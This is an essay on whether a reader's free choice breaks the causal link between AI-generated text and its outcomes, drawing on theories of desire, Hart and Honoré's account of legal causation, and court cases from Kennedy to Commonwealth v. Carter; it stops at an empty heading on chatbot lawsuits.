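# Intervening human choices between AI-generated text and its consequences in the world

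## The argument from a reader's free choice, and the theory of desire it targets

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. A model that does nothing else can change the world only through people who read the text and decide what to do about it. Such a decision is an *intervening choice*, meaning that it comes after an earlier act and before an outcome that would not have occurred without it. Courts dealt with these choices long before chatbots existed, under the doctrine of *novus actus interveniens* (Latin for "new intervening act"). *Legal causation*, CLIC's guide to Hong Kong law, explains that a defendant whose wrongdoing led to an injury can escape liability if a later, independent event breaks the chain of causation. That event can be another person's decision.

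When a reader freely chooses how to act on a language model's text, does that choice break the causal link between the model and what the reader does? Does it also weaken the case for saying that the model wanted the outcome? The second question has some practical importance, because anyone inferring a system's goals from the results it gets needs to know which results to count. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that much of the worry about AI safety assumes that AI systems will have goals, usually without an argument that they can.

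In one harmless example, a woman asks a chatbot about a petition to keep her town's library open on Saturdays. The model advises her to sign and gives its reasons. She thinks them over, finds them good, and signs. Nobody lies to her or hurries her, but she would not have signed without the advice, which makes it a *but-for cause* of her signature. It is natural to say that she signed the petition and the model did not. It is less obvious whether the model brought about the signature, or whether the signature is evidence that the model wanted it.

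### Desire as a disposition to act

That last point depends on what desire is. Someone who wants tea will usually make some, but she will also enjoy the thought of tea and keep returning to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory treats only the first of these effects as essential. On this *dispositional theory of desire*, to desire something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. A disposition is a tendency that exists even when it doesn't show, as sugar is soluble even in the packet.

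The theory grew out of a simpler idea, which the encyclopedia takes from Elizabeth Anscombe, that the basic sign of wanting something is trying to get it. But a person can want something without trying to get it, such as when they crave a mango but stay on the sofa because the shop is too far away. The simple version of the theory is therefore in terms of dispositions. An organism desires p (where p is some state of affairs, such as having a mango) if it is disposed to act so as to bring p about.

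Critics object that the simple version counts too much as desire. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she does not want to stutter. Likewise, the simple version implies that a language model that works the same stock phrase into every answer desires to use that phrase.

The usual remedy is to bring in the agent's beliefs. In one version, which the encyclopedia associates with Michael Smith, an organism desires p if it is ready to do whatever it believes is likely to bring p about. By this test, the woman with the stutter does not desire to stutter, since she has no tendency to look for new ways of stuttering. Writers on AI tend to quote a different version, from Robert Stalnaker's 1984 book *Inquiry*. To desire p, in his account, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about if one's beliefs were true. He defined belief as a disposition to act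 in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true, so neither state can be specified without the other.

Suppose the model believes that the petition is open, that the reader cares about the library, and that certain sorts of reasons will matter to her. On Stalnaker's version, the model desires her signature if it is disposed to write things that would tend to lead her to sign if those beliefs were true. If the petition in fact closed yesterday, the advice cannot succeed, but the model may still desire the signature, because the advice would have tended to produce one had the petition been open. If instead the model argued against signing and the reader signed out of contrariness, her signature would not be evidence that the model desired it.

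The belief condition leaves some problems unsolved. Read strictly, Stalnaker's formula still counts the stutter as desired, because a person who stutters would go on stuttering in a world where all her beliefs were true. The formula excludes the stutter only if it is read as requiring that actions change when beliefs do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief itself makes him serve that way. He is doing what he believes will bring about a double fault, but he does not want one. Some philosophers reply that a desire must have the *function* of producing its object, which a nervous belief lacks. The theory also seems to miss some desires, such as the desire that a committee decide in one's favour regardless of what one does, because no action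 could be a way of satisfying it.

Even so, this is the theory to test. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, note that Timothy Schroeder, who opposes it, calls it the "standard theory" of desire. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, also treats it as the mainstream view while defending a rival, on which to desire something is to feel pleasure, or be disposed to feel it, in imagining the thing. If Smithies is right, a disposition to act is neither necessary nor sufficient for desire, and a model without feelings has no desires whatever its readers do. An argument about who brings outcomes about therefore matters mainly for theories that define desire by action, such as Stalnaker's, in which the words "bring it about" are central.

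### Why writing text can count as acting

A language model might seem to fail the dispositional test because it does not act. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the problem of affordances, where an affordance is an action open to an agent. A model on its own has no body. It outputs text, or more exactly a probability for each possible next piece of text, and this does not look like something complex actions could be built from.

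The first of their two replies is that the limitation is fragile, since engineers have already connected language models to robots. With Google's PaLM-E, a user can ask in writing for a bag of crisps from the counter, and a robotic limb will sort through the objects there and pick it up. This reply applies to some systems, but not to a model that only writes.

Goldstein and Levinstein's second reply, which is more relevant here, is that text offers a rich enough range of alternatives to count as a space of actions in its own right. Much human action now consists of typing, they argue, and a person who did everything through a keyboard could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues on games, including the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.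 The earlier of two ChatGPT models tended to make higher offers as proposer if it had previously played the responder. The later model did not change its offers, but it asked for less as responder after a turn as proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a hint that models can plan around other agents. The game is also a small example of the present problem, since what a proposer gets depends on another player's decision to accept.

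Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini likewise count verbal behaviour as action when they ask what the dispositional theory implies for AI. Frankish (2024) does not go this far. *What are large language models doing?* starts from J. L. Austin's division between saying something, what one does *in* saying it, and what one does *by* saying it. Writing "you should sign" is the first, advising the reader to sign is the second, and convincing the reader is the third. A speaker can advise someone just by using the right words to a hearer who understands them, but convincing the hearer depends on a response that the speaker does not control.

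Frankish holds that models do not even advise. He argues that they have no needs that communication could meet, so the only desire worth ascribing to them is a desire to play the "chat game" by giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Other philosophers would accept that models can perform some speech acts, particularly assertion; *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites work on both sides. If Frankish is right, the model in the petition case wanted to make a good move in a conversation and had no interest in the library. But his argument depends on the claim that models lack needs and does not involve the reader's freedom.

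Most of the other doubts about whether models desire anything would also stand if no human ever read what a model wrote. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat is instability: small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a good deal, which makes it hard to identify a single goal behind it. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own desires, or that a stable aim such as pleasing the user might underlie the behaviour, but they leave the matter open. Experimenters have also begun to test for desires directly, and *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models did not adjust the quality of their work to obtain outcomes that matched their stated preferences.

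Many systems now do more than write for readers. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that use code editors, web browsers and file systems, break a task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails. Such an agent could fill in a web form itself, and the result would then not depend on a reader's choice. These systems raise other complications; for instance, the user's prompt sets their goals. The question about readers concerns only outcomes that depend on people's choices, but that includes much of what tool-using agents do. An agent that sends an email, for example, usually needs somebody to act on it.

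### The argument in five steps

Someone can grant that writing text is acting, and that a model could in principle have desires in Stalnaker's sense, yet still deny that the signature on the petition has any bearing on what the model wants. The *argument from intervening choice* goes as follows.

1. Outcomes are evidence of what a system desires when the system brings them about.
2. A model that only writes text reaches the world only through its readers' choices.
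3. A free, informed choice breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and a later outcome.
4. So the model does not bring about the outcomes that come through such choices.
5. So those outcomes are no evidence that the model desired them.

Step 1 follows almost directly from the theory of desire. If a desire is a disposition to bring something about, then a system shows the desire by bringing that thing about. Step 1 also fits interpretationism, a related view on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein summarise an interpretationist's account of a system's desires as "the goals promoted by its actions". Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods that look for desires inside the network are too fragile unless researchers ground them in what models do.

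Step 2 just describes the kind of system in question. In the petition case, the model's text appears on the reader's screen, and what happens after that depends on her choice.

Step 3 comes from the law, mainly from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Their *voluntary intervention principle* holds that a free, deliberate and informed act intended to exploit a situation breaks the causal connection with whoever created it. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the principle with a case in which Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Anne's spill is a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but the law no longer considers it one if he acted out of malice. They remark that this seems natural to legal theorists but often strange to philosophers.

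The conclusion would unsettle some existing work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town whose inhabitants are *language agents*, programs that add memory and planning to a language model. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used the answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read this as part of a disposition to bring about a successful party, and so as evidence that the agent desires one. In *The agency in language agents*, Patrick Butlin doubts the example on other grounds, questioning whether such systems are agents at all, given that they select their outputs by querying a language model. Even setting that doubt aside, if the guests were human instead of simulated, the party would depend on people deciding to come. If each guest's free decision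 breaks the link between the host's actions and the party, then a full room is no evidence that the host wanted one. The same would hold for a human host who sent out invitations.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 each need something to be true:

- **Step 3:** a free and informed choice must really end the causal connection, even when the person is following advice and has no wish to exploit anything.
- **Step 4:** an agent must be unable to bring something about unless an unbroken causal connection, in the sense of step 3, runs from its act to the outcome.
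- **Step 5:** outcomes must be evidence of desire *only* when the system brings them about, which is a stronger claim than step 1.

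## Hart and Honoré on voluntary acts that break a causal chain

Judges deciding whether a defendant caused a loss often say they are applying common sense, but they seldom explain what it consists of. Hart and Honoré, two Oxford legal philosophers, tried to spell it out in *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985). According to Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, they first drew principles from how people talk about causes outside the courtroom. They then went through decisions in criminal law, contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) to see whether judges were following the same principles.

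People need such principles because every event has many but-for causes. A fire needs oxygen and something to burn as well as a spark. John Stuart Mill concluded that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that, philosophically speaking, nobody has any right to call just one of them the cause. People routinely do so anyway, which psychologists call *causal selection*. Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, points out that people who disagree about the cause of something often agree about which conditions mattered and differ only over which one to single out.

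### Abnormal events and free choices

For Hart and Honoré, a cause is essentially something that interferes with the normal course of events. Summers calls this the abnormality principle. People explain a fire by citing a short circuit, lightning or a dropped cigarette, not oxygen. But if a fire starts in a laboratory that takes precautions to keep oxygen out, the oxygen may well be the cause.

What is normal depends on human habits and expectations as well as on nature, so a failure to act can also be a cause, such as driving in the dark without lights. It can also depend on who is asking. In Hart and Honoré's example of a famine, which Dray discusses, a local peasant and the officials of a world food authority may agree on every fact about the weather and the harvest but still name different causes. The peasant blames the drought, because in most years there is enough rain for the crops.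 The officials blame the government for failing to store grain, because they know that droughts happen there from time to time and expect governments to prepare for them.

The second principle, which Summers calls the choice principle, gives special weight to free and deliberate human action. In Hart and Honoré's example, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to die out when B, who has nothing to do with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. B's act replaces A's as the cause. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, people would trace the fire back to A. In each case the forest would have survived without the later event, but only pouring the petrol involved a choice. Hart and Honoré held that a voluntary act can be the cause even when it was natural and probable, which is why they needed a separate principle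 for choice.

In Dray's summary, people trace a series of causes back *to* an abnormal event or a voluntary act but are reluctant to trace it back *through* one. If a man who knows that a hurricane is coming loosens the bracing on his neighbour's roof and the roof collapses, he is the cause of the collapse. Anyone investigating it will trace it back through the loose bracing to the man, and will usually stop there.

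Hart and Honoré use an analogy, which Steward (2014) quotes at length in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, to explain why a voluntary choice breaks the causal chain. In the simplest cases of responsibility, people don't mention causes and say only "he pushed it" or "he broke it". "He caused a fire" describes a longer-range version, in which the person acts and ordinary conditions bring about the result. When the outcome also needs somebody else's decision, it no longer looks like an extension of what the first person did, so the comparison with "he did it" fails. This fits the petition case, where it is natural to say that the woman, not the model, signed. But the analogy concerns only how far one description applies. It leaves open whether another description, such as "he talked her into it", still connects the first person to the result.

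Honoré later gave a reason for such a limit in *Causation in the law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). He argued that people would lose some of their sense of identity if they had to share their successes and failures with everyone who had made them possible. A student's exam success, for example, would belong equally to her parents, teachers, doctor and whoever paid her grant.

### The conditions on a chain-breaking act

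Hart and Honoré's voluntary intervention principle applies only to some free choices. Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, gives the wording that the House of Lords took from their book. The second person's act must be free, deliberate, informed and meant to exploit the situation, and that person must not be acting in concert with the first actor. Hart and Honoré claimed only that such an act *normally* relieves the first actor of criminal responsibility.

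By "free, deliberate and informed" they meant something demanding. As Dray explains, a fully voluntary act in their sense is one that is free of a number of defects. His account, together with a lecture handout on the book, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, gives roughly this list:

- **Incapacity.** The person is unconscious or cannot control their body.
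- **Mistake or deception.** The person lacks knowledge that matters to the decision, perhaps because the first actor lied.
- **Coercion.** The person acts under a threat.
- **Duty.** The person acts under a pressing legal or moral obligation.
- **No fair choice.** The person is in a predicament, for instance one that the first actor created, and has only one real option.

Several of the factors that determine whether an act is voluntary call for value judgements, as Dray shows. An act done at gunpoint is involuntary, unlike one done to avoid a frown, because the threatened interest matters much more. Obligations need assessing too, since someone who borrows a car and promises the owner to brake only at major intersections has no duty to run over a pedestrian mid-block. So two people who agree about everything that happened to a reader of AI-generated text might still disagree about whether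 her choice was free enough to break the causal chain.

The woman in the petition case clearly made a voluntary decision by Hart and Honoré's criteria. Nobody threatened her, lied to her or left her without alternatives, and she had no duty to sign. If the model had invented the library's plan to close on Saturdays, her decision would have been uninformed, and on Hart and Honoré's account it would not have broken the causal chain. The argument from intervening choice therefore applies, at most, to readers whose decisions have none of the listed defects.

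The woman's case fits the condition about exploiting a situation less well. B exploits A's fire by using it for his own purpose. The woman considers the model's advice and follows it, but she doesn't use it in that way. It is less clear whether she and the model act in concert. They have made no agreement, and "partners" seems too strong a word for them, but she does exactly what the model recommended. Step 3 of the argument omits both conditions, so it is broader than the principle it comes from.

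### Explaining an event and attributing it

Hart and Honoré distinguished two reasons for asking about a cause. In an explanatory inquiry, we don't yet know why something happened. In an attributive inquiry, we may already know the facts but want to decide who or what to hold responsible. Dray illustrates the difference with a plane crash. Investigators who don't know why the plane crashed may discover a mechanical fault and trace it to a careless mechanic. But if everyone already knows about the fault, and knows that the pilot could have corrected it and didn't, the question is whether to attribute the crash to the pilot or the mechanic. The answer is an *attributive judgement*, as are most causal judgements in law.

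Hart and Honoré claimed that explanatory and attributive inquiries use the same two principles. Dray agrees that their theory gives no way to tell the two kinds of judgement apart. He infers that if the attributive inquiry should stop at the pilot, an explanation that went back to the mechanic was mistaken.

The argument from intervening choice relies on Hart and Honoré's claim that explanation follows the same principles as assigning responsibility. Someone who asks whether the signature shows what the model wanted isn't trying to hold the model liable. If the choice principle applied only to assigning responsibility, it would have no obvious bearing on that question.

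There is some reason to doubt the claim. Honoré reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that critics see no good reason to apply criteria for explanation to attribution, and that doing so in civil law can leave a person who was careless for a moment with enormous losses to pay. The petition suggests another doubt, about explanation itself. Suppose four hundred people sign overnight, and a librarian wants to know why. "Four hundred people freely decided to" is true, but she would learn much more from hearing that a popular chatbot had begun recommending the petition. The natural explanation here is the chatbot's recommendation, even though many free choices came between it and the result.

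A defender of Hart and Honoré could reply that explanations always depend on what the questioner finds abnormal. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website that shares its title with their book, illustrates this with the attacks of 2001. A physicist, a psychiatrist and a political scientist would each give a different account of what brought down the World Trade Center. Still, the librarian's explanation would be strange if we always had to stop tracing causes at a free choice, and Hart and Honoré did not think we always do.

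### Giving someone a reason or an opportunity

The abnormality and choice principles belong to what Hart and Honoré called the central notion of causation. Hart and Honoré also recognised two other notions, which summaries of their theory often leave out. Summers discusses only the central notion, but mentions in a footnote that the book also deals with "interpersonal transactions" and "opportunities". The chapter headings of the 1959 edition reflect this division. The part on tort has a chapter on causing harm, then one on "inducing wrongful acts" and "occasioning harm". The part on criminal law has a chapter on causing harm, then one on "causing, inducing, permitting others to act".

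In an interpersonal transaction, one person gives another a reason to act, for example by bribing, advising or persuading them. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout presents this as an exception to the rule that a voluntary act breaks the causal chain. Even a fully voluntary act may leave the chain unbroken if the first person gave the second a good reason for it, and people then naturally speak of the first as "inducing" or "procuring" the act. If A pays B to kill A's enemy, A is still connected to the death even if B thinks the offer over for a week and accepts it with a clear head.

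Honoré describes the connection more cautiously in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He writes that the ways of influencing other people that can make someone legally responsible include advising, encouraging, helping, permitting, coercing, deceiving, misinforming and providing opportunities. People would naturally say that someone who coerces or deceives another has *caused* them to act. In other cases they would not say this, although the weaker relationship is in some respects analogous to a causal one. He calls the whole range "causal or near-causal" and asks whether any single theory could account for it. According to the entry on Gardner's website, Hart and Honoré were similarly reluctant in their book to treat helping or encouraging a criminal as straightforwardly causal.

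According to the handout, the causal chain survives advice, while Honoré says advice creates a link that is weaker than causing and of a somewhat different kind. His version deserves more weight because he co-wrote the book, and the handout is a teacher's summary of excerpts. More important here, both agree that an adviser still has some connection to what another person does after freely deciding to follow the advice.

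Two difficulties help explain why Honoré would treat advice as a special case. Steward explains that Hart and Honoré thought every ordinary causal claim depends on some generalisation, however rough, such as that lighted cigarettes tend to set fire to dry bracken. Human decisions follow such patterns much less reliably. The but-for test can also fail, because advice is often one reason among several. Honoré observes that it may be impossible to know whether the person would have decided differently without the advice, and that we can say only that the reasons together were enough. The petition case is unusually clear in this respect because we are told that the woman would not have signed without the advice.

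Providing an opportunity is a weaker contribution. If someone leaves a car unlocked and a thief drives it away, the thief's free act would normally break the chain. Hart and Honoré made an exception where people commonly exploit such an opportunity to do harm, or where the risk that they will is appreciable, as when the car is left unlocked in an area full of car thieves. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout raises the worry that this exception may be circular. Whether the risk was great enough seems to depend on whether the owner was negligent, but the causal question was supposed to help settle who was negligent.

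Not everyone accepts that the difference between reasons and opportunities is causal. Courts are less ready to say that a botched rescue breaks the chain than that a theft does. The entry on Gardner's website suggests this is because a wrongdoer bears more of the risk of what he gives others a reason to do, such as rescuing his victim, than of what he merely gives them the chance to do. On that view, courts are deciding who should pay when things go wrong, and the rescuer's act is no more an effect of the original wrong than the thief's is.

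### The petition under each heading

Small changes to the petition case move it from one category to another. Suppose the woman follows the model's link, copies the names and addresses of the other signatories and sends them threatening letters. She is exploiting a situation for her own ends, and the advice gave her no reason to do it. The central notion applies, and her choice breaks the causal chain between the advice and the letters.

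Now suppose the model mentions the petition in a list of local news without recommending it. That gives her an opportunity to sign. Hart and Honoré's exception covers only opportunities to do harm, and signing a petition harms nobody, so her choice probably breaks the chain. One could extend the exception to harmless acts. Honoré notes that historians, unlike lawyers, trace responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Under the extended exception, whether her choice breaks the chain would depend largely on how often people sign petitions they happen to read about.

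In the original case, the model recommends signing, and she signs for the reasons it gives. If the model were a human friend, this would plainly be an interpersonal transaction. It would still be one even though she chose freely, because persuasion, unlike force, leaves the decision to the other person. Hart and Honoré's own theory therefore seems to count against step 3 when a reader follows advice, which is the case where the argument most needs that step.

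Someone defending the argument could fall back on Honoré's remark that people wouldn't naturally say an adviser *causes* what the other person does. This gives a weaker version of step 3, in which the reader's free choice means that the model did not cause the signature in the everyday sense. But for step 4, the defender would then have to show that persuading someone to do a thing isn't a way of bringing it about, even if it isn't a way of causing it. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, would resist even the weaker version. He argues that accomplices contribute causally to a crime, and that they differ from the main offender in making their difference *through* what the offender does.

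A better defence is to deny, as Frankish does, that the model advises anybody. It would then not be a party to any transaction, and the woman would have found reasons in a piece of text without anyone giving them to her, as she might in words arranged by accident. The law traces harm to animals, vehicles and fires, so a model could still be an early link in a causal chain without being an adviser. But the exception for reasons would no longer stop her choice from breaking that chain. How well Hart and Honoré's theory supports step 3 therefore depends partly on whether a model can give someone advice, which their book did not consider.

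### Objections to the method

Legal scholars have mostly turned against the theory. Jane Stapleton, one of its leading critics, objects first that Hart and Honoré drew their principles from their own sense of how people use words. She calls this technique deceptive, though readers find its results easy to accept, and says the principles may only reflect how lawyers talk. In particular, she calls their definition of "voluntary" a remarkable departure from ordinary usage and suspects that they narrowed it to fit the cases. She has a point, since most people would say that a lifeguard who swims out to a drowning child does so voluntarily, even though it is her duty.

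Richard Wright makes a similar complaint about usage in *The Nightmare and the Noble Dream* (2008), where he calls the principles "allegedly causal." He also finds it puzzling that Hart defended them at all. Hart was then developing a theory of law that denies any necessary connection between law and morality, and Wright thinks the premises of the book on causation flatly contradict that theory.

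These complaints reflect a different view of what courts are doing. Stapleton and Wright are *causal minimalists*, who hold that the only truly causal question is whether the defendant's conduct was among the conditions that produced the harm. They hold that any further question, including whether a later choice relieves the defendant of liability, is a matter of legal policy, such as what the broken rule was meant to prevent.

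Summers concedes that the method was flawed, but points out that the critics rely just as heavily on their own intuitions. He adds that psychologists have since tested both principles and found good support for them, with some refinements. He also thinks the critics are attacking a stronger claim than the book makes. Hart and Honoré accepted that legal policy affects decisions and argued only that common-sense principles affect them too. In his view, they were not trying to justify the law or to say what causation really is. They acknowledged that people who came to understand these principles might not want to be governed by them.

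This defence of the book is convincing, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to use it for step 3. If the minimalists are right, the woman's decision affects who is responsible for the signature but does not change the causal facts. If Summers is right, the choice principle correctly describes how judges and ordinary people pick out causes, but he expressly claims nothing further about causation. Honoré himself wrote that the "breaks" in a causal chain are not physical gaps in the course of events.

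The entry on Gardner's website describes a man with a stab wound he would have survived, who drowns when a bridge collapses under the ambulance taking him to hospital. The law is likely to treat the collapse as breaking the causal chain, although he was on the bridge only because of the stabbing. No account of his death is complete without the collapse, but it is much harder to see why including it should mean leaving out the stabbing. The same is true of including the woman's decision in an account of how she came to sign.

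## How courts treat a person's own choice, from drug cases to chatbot lawsuits

The leading English decision on a person's own choice is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, from 2007. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction because the other man had made a free and informed decision to take the drug.

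Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, quoted Hart and Honoré with approval but stated the rule more broadly than they did. As du Bois-Pedain reports in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, he said that one person does not cause another's act if the other "makes a voluntary and informed decision to act in that way". Like step 3 of the argument from intervening choice, his version omits their conditions about exploiting the situation and acting in concert, so *Kennedy* supports step 3 better than their book does. The woman who signs the library petition is an adult of sound mind making an informed decision, so by Lord Bingham's rule the model did not cause her to sign.

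*Kennedy* is an odd example of free choice, though. The man who died was an addict, and as du Bois-Pedain points out, philosophers often use an addict taking a drug as their standard example of someone who is not free. *Involuntary Voluntary Action* (2023), an article on the same cases, adds that nobody asked the Lords to decide whether he acted freely; they assumed that he did. The decision therefore gives little help in working out which choices are free, though it does establish what follows when one is.

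### Later acts that left the first person responsible

In other cases, courts have held the first person responsible even though someone else acted later. In *R v Roberts* (1971), a young woman jumped from a moving car to escape the driver's sexual advances. The court held that he had caused her injuries, because her reaction was foreseeable. Only a reaction so "daft" that no reasonable person could have expected it would have broken the chain of causation.

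In *R v Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed a woman who then refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. The court upheld his manslaughter conviction because an attacker must take his victim as he finds her, including her beliefs as well as her body. In *R v Pagett* (1983), a man used a girl as a shield while he shot at police officers, who fired back and killed her. He was also guilty of manslaughter, because the officers were defending themselves and doing their duty.

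Du Bois-Pedain argues that the formula "free, deliberate and informed" cannot explain these results. A panicked jump from a car is much less free than a considered refusal of treatment on religious grounds. Yet the court in *Roberts* said that a foolish enough jump would break the chain of causation, while the refusal in *Blaue* did not. The shooting in *Pagett* was voluntary enough to make the police civilly liable for negligence, but apparently not to relieve the man who used the girl as a shield. Courts are similarly reluctant to let careless medical treatment break the chain, even when the doctor may be liable for it.

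One difference between these cases and *Kennedy* is that the woman in the car and the woman with the stab wound had to react to what a man had done to them, while the man with the syringe could have put it down. Most readers of AI-generated text are closer to his position, since they can ignore the text.

Mental illness can also make a choice less than fully free. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), an accident for which an employer was responsible left a man severely depressed, and he later took his own life. The House of Lords held that his widow could still recover compensation. Lord Bingham explained that the doctrine of novus actus interveniens exists because it is unfair to make people pay for damage that somebody else caused. A voluntary, informed decision by an adult of sound mind could relieve the employer of liability, but this man's illness had impaired his judgement. Several of the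 judges nevertheless thought that a person in his position might keep enough control to share responsibility, in which case a court could reduce the damages.

### Two cases that strain the formula

In *R v Wallace*, a woman threw acid on her former partner, meaning to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would want to be with him. He survived, in constant pain and dependent on nurses. After doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, his home country. Belgian doctors found his request voluntary and well considered and carried it out. Prosecutors in England then charged the woman with murder.

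The trial judge thought that she had no case to answer for murder because of the man's request and the doctors' decision. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2018 and said that the jury should decide whether, at the time of the attack, it was reasonably foreseeable that he would take his own life because of his injuries. The jury acquitted her of murder, and she received a life sentence for a lesser offence.

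Belgian law had required almost exactly the qualities that the formula lists, so *Wallace* ought to have been an easy case for the defence. *Involuntary Voluntary Action* criticises the Court of Appeal for accepting that a decision voluntary enough for euthanasia might still be involuntary for causation, and attributes this to the moral pressure of a terrible case. Du Bois-Pedain thinks the court was right to leave the charge to the jury, because the man had clung to life for as long as he had any hope of recovery and the attack was by far the main reason he gave up. Her argument does not depend on his decision lacking any of the listed qualities. She also sees no reason for the doctors' care to count in the attacker's favour. Patients want their doctors to be as deliberate and informed as possible, so it would be strange if this made treatment more likely to break the chain of causation.

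In *R v Field* (2021), the defendant, Field, had persuaded an older man that he loved him, and stood to inherit under his will. He spent months secretly drugging the man to make him think he was losing his mind. One evening, intending the man to die, Field encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, and the man died. The Court of Appeal upheld Field's conviction for murder. It reasoned that the man's decision to drink was not informed, because he didn't know that Field wanted him dead.

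In *Field*, the court compared the man who drank the whisky to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him. Few people would quarrel with the verdict, but the comparison is not very convincing. The swimmer thinks the swim is safe because of the promise. The man knew that he was drinking whisky, and du Bois-Pedain doubts that people usually think of their drinking companions as emergency help. *Involuntary Voluntary Action* suggests that the court should have relied instead on Field's omission, because he had taken on a duty to look after the man and then failed to get help.

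If the court's reasoning is sound, a reader's decision to follow advice might not break the chain of causation when the adviser hid a purpose that made following it more dangerous, even if she had correct information about everything else. Signing a petition to keep a library open is not dangerous, so *Field* does not affect that case.

### What the first person foresaw or intended

Du Bois-Pedain concludes that courts consider several things the formula leaves out, particularly foreseeability and the first person's intention. Requiring harm to be foreseeable protects people from blame for bad luck. If nobody could have expected an act to lead to harm, the chance of that harm was no reason not to do it.

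Lawyers also say that "intended consequences are never too remote". A person who means to cause a death may be responsible for it even if it happens in a way nobody could have predicted. Du Bois-Pedain defends this with the same argument about reasons. Someone who is trying to kill already has a decisive reason to stop, however unlikely the plan is to succeed. She adds that this holds only when the criminal law forbids bringing about the outcome, because the prohibition supplies the reason. Hoping for the outcome is also not enough. A man who suggests a cruise to his rich uncle, hoping that the ship will sink, is not responsible for the death if it does, because recommending a holiday does not amount to a plan to kill.

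Intention does not always outweigh a later free choice. In *R v Latif* (1996), a man in Pakistan handed over heroin that he wanted smuggled into Britain, and a British customs officer carried it in as part of an investigation. The House of Lords held that the officer's free act prevented the man from being guilty of the completed importation, even though the heroin had arrived as he intended. It upheld his conviction only because the offence also covered attempts. *Latif* is perhaps the best legal authority for step 3, but the officer was working against the smuggler for purposes of his own, which is very different from taking someone's advice.

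Applying the rule on intention to a language model requires knowing what the model intended, which is what the argument from intervening choice is about.

In *R v Hughes* (2013), the UK Supreme Court limited responsibility without relying on a later choice. Hughes was driving carefully, but without a licence or insurance, when an oncoming driver who was tired and high on heroin swerved into him and died. It was an offence to *cause* a death by driving without a licence or insurance, and the other man would not have died in that collision if Hughes had stayed at home. The court still held that Hughes had not caused the death, because there was nothing to criticise in how he drove. The ruling makes sense as a judgement about whom to blame but is peculiar as a description of the crash, which lends some support to the causal minimalists' complaint that courts use the word "cause" to settle matters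 of fairness.

### Why the law has separate rules for accomplices

If free choices always broke the chain of causation, someone who hired a killer would not cause the victim's death. The law convicts that person anyway, through separate rules that make people who aid, encourage or procure a crime liable for it along with the person who commits it. According to the legal theorists Glanville Williams and Sanford Kadish, these rules exist because the instigator would otherwise escape conviction. Kadish reasoned that people do not cause each other's free acts in the way that a spark causes a fire.

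Du Bois-Pedain disagrees about what the special rules for accomplices are for. She argues that an accomplice's influence can be causal, and that the rules change the terms on which the law holds accomplices responsible. If she is right, the rules are no evidence for step 3. They are some evidence for it if Kadish is right, but his view also separates causing an outcome from being answerable for it, which makes it harder to infer from "the model did not cause the signature" that "the signature has nothing to do with the model".

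A person can normally be an accomplice only to a crime. The man in *Kennedy* committed no crime by injecting himself, so Kennedy could not be his accomplice. The same problem arises with suicide, which is no longer a crime in England, so Parliament made it a separate offence in the Suicide Act 1961 to encourage or assist a suicide. California has a similar law. Prosecutors under such laws don't have to prove that the encouragement caused the death.

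### A conviction for words alone

Massachusetts had no such law in 2014, when Conrad Roy, who was 18, took his own life. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, who was 17, had been urging him by text message to do it, but she was not with him when he died. Prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter, so they had to prove that she had caused his death, although she had only communicated with him.

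The trial judge convicted Carter in 2017, but not because of her text messages. Roy had begun a suicide attempt and then stopped because he was frightened, which in the judge's view broke the chain of causation he had started. Carter then told him over the phone to go on, and she did nothing to get him help when he did. The judge held that this conduct caused his death. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, accepting that Carter had known how vulnerable Roy was and that her pressure had overcome what was left of his will to live.

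*Commonwealth v. Carter* shows that a court can hold a person responsible for a death because of words sent from a distance. It doesn't show that words can cause a free act, because the court reasoned that Roy's choice was not free. That reasoning is consistent with Hart and Honoré's account. The judge's refusal to rely on the earlier messages also shows how hard it is to prove that encouragement made the difference to someone already thinking about suicide. Even the phone call came to light mainly through a message that Carter later sent to a friend.

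### The lawsuits over chatbot conversations

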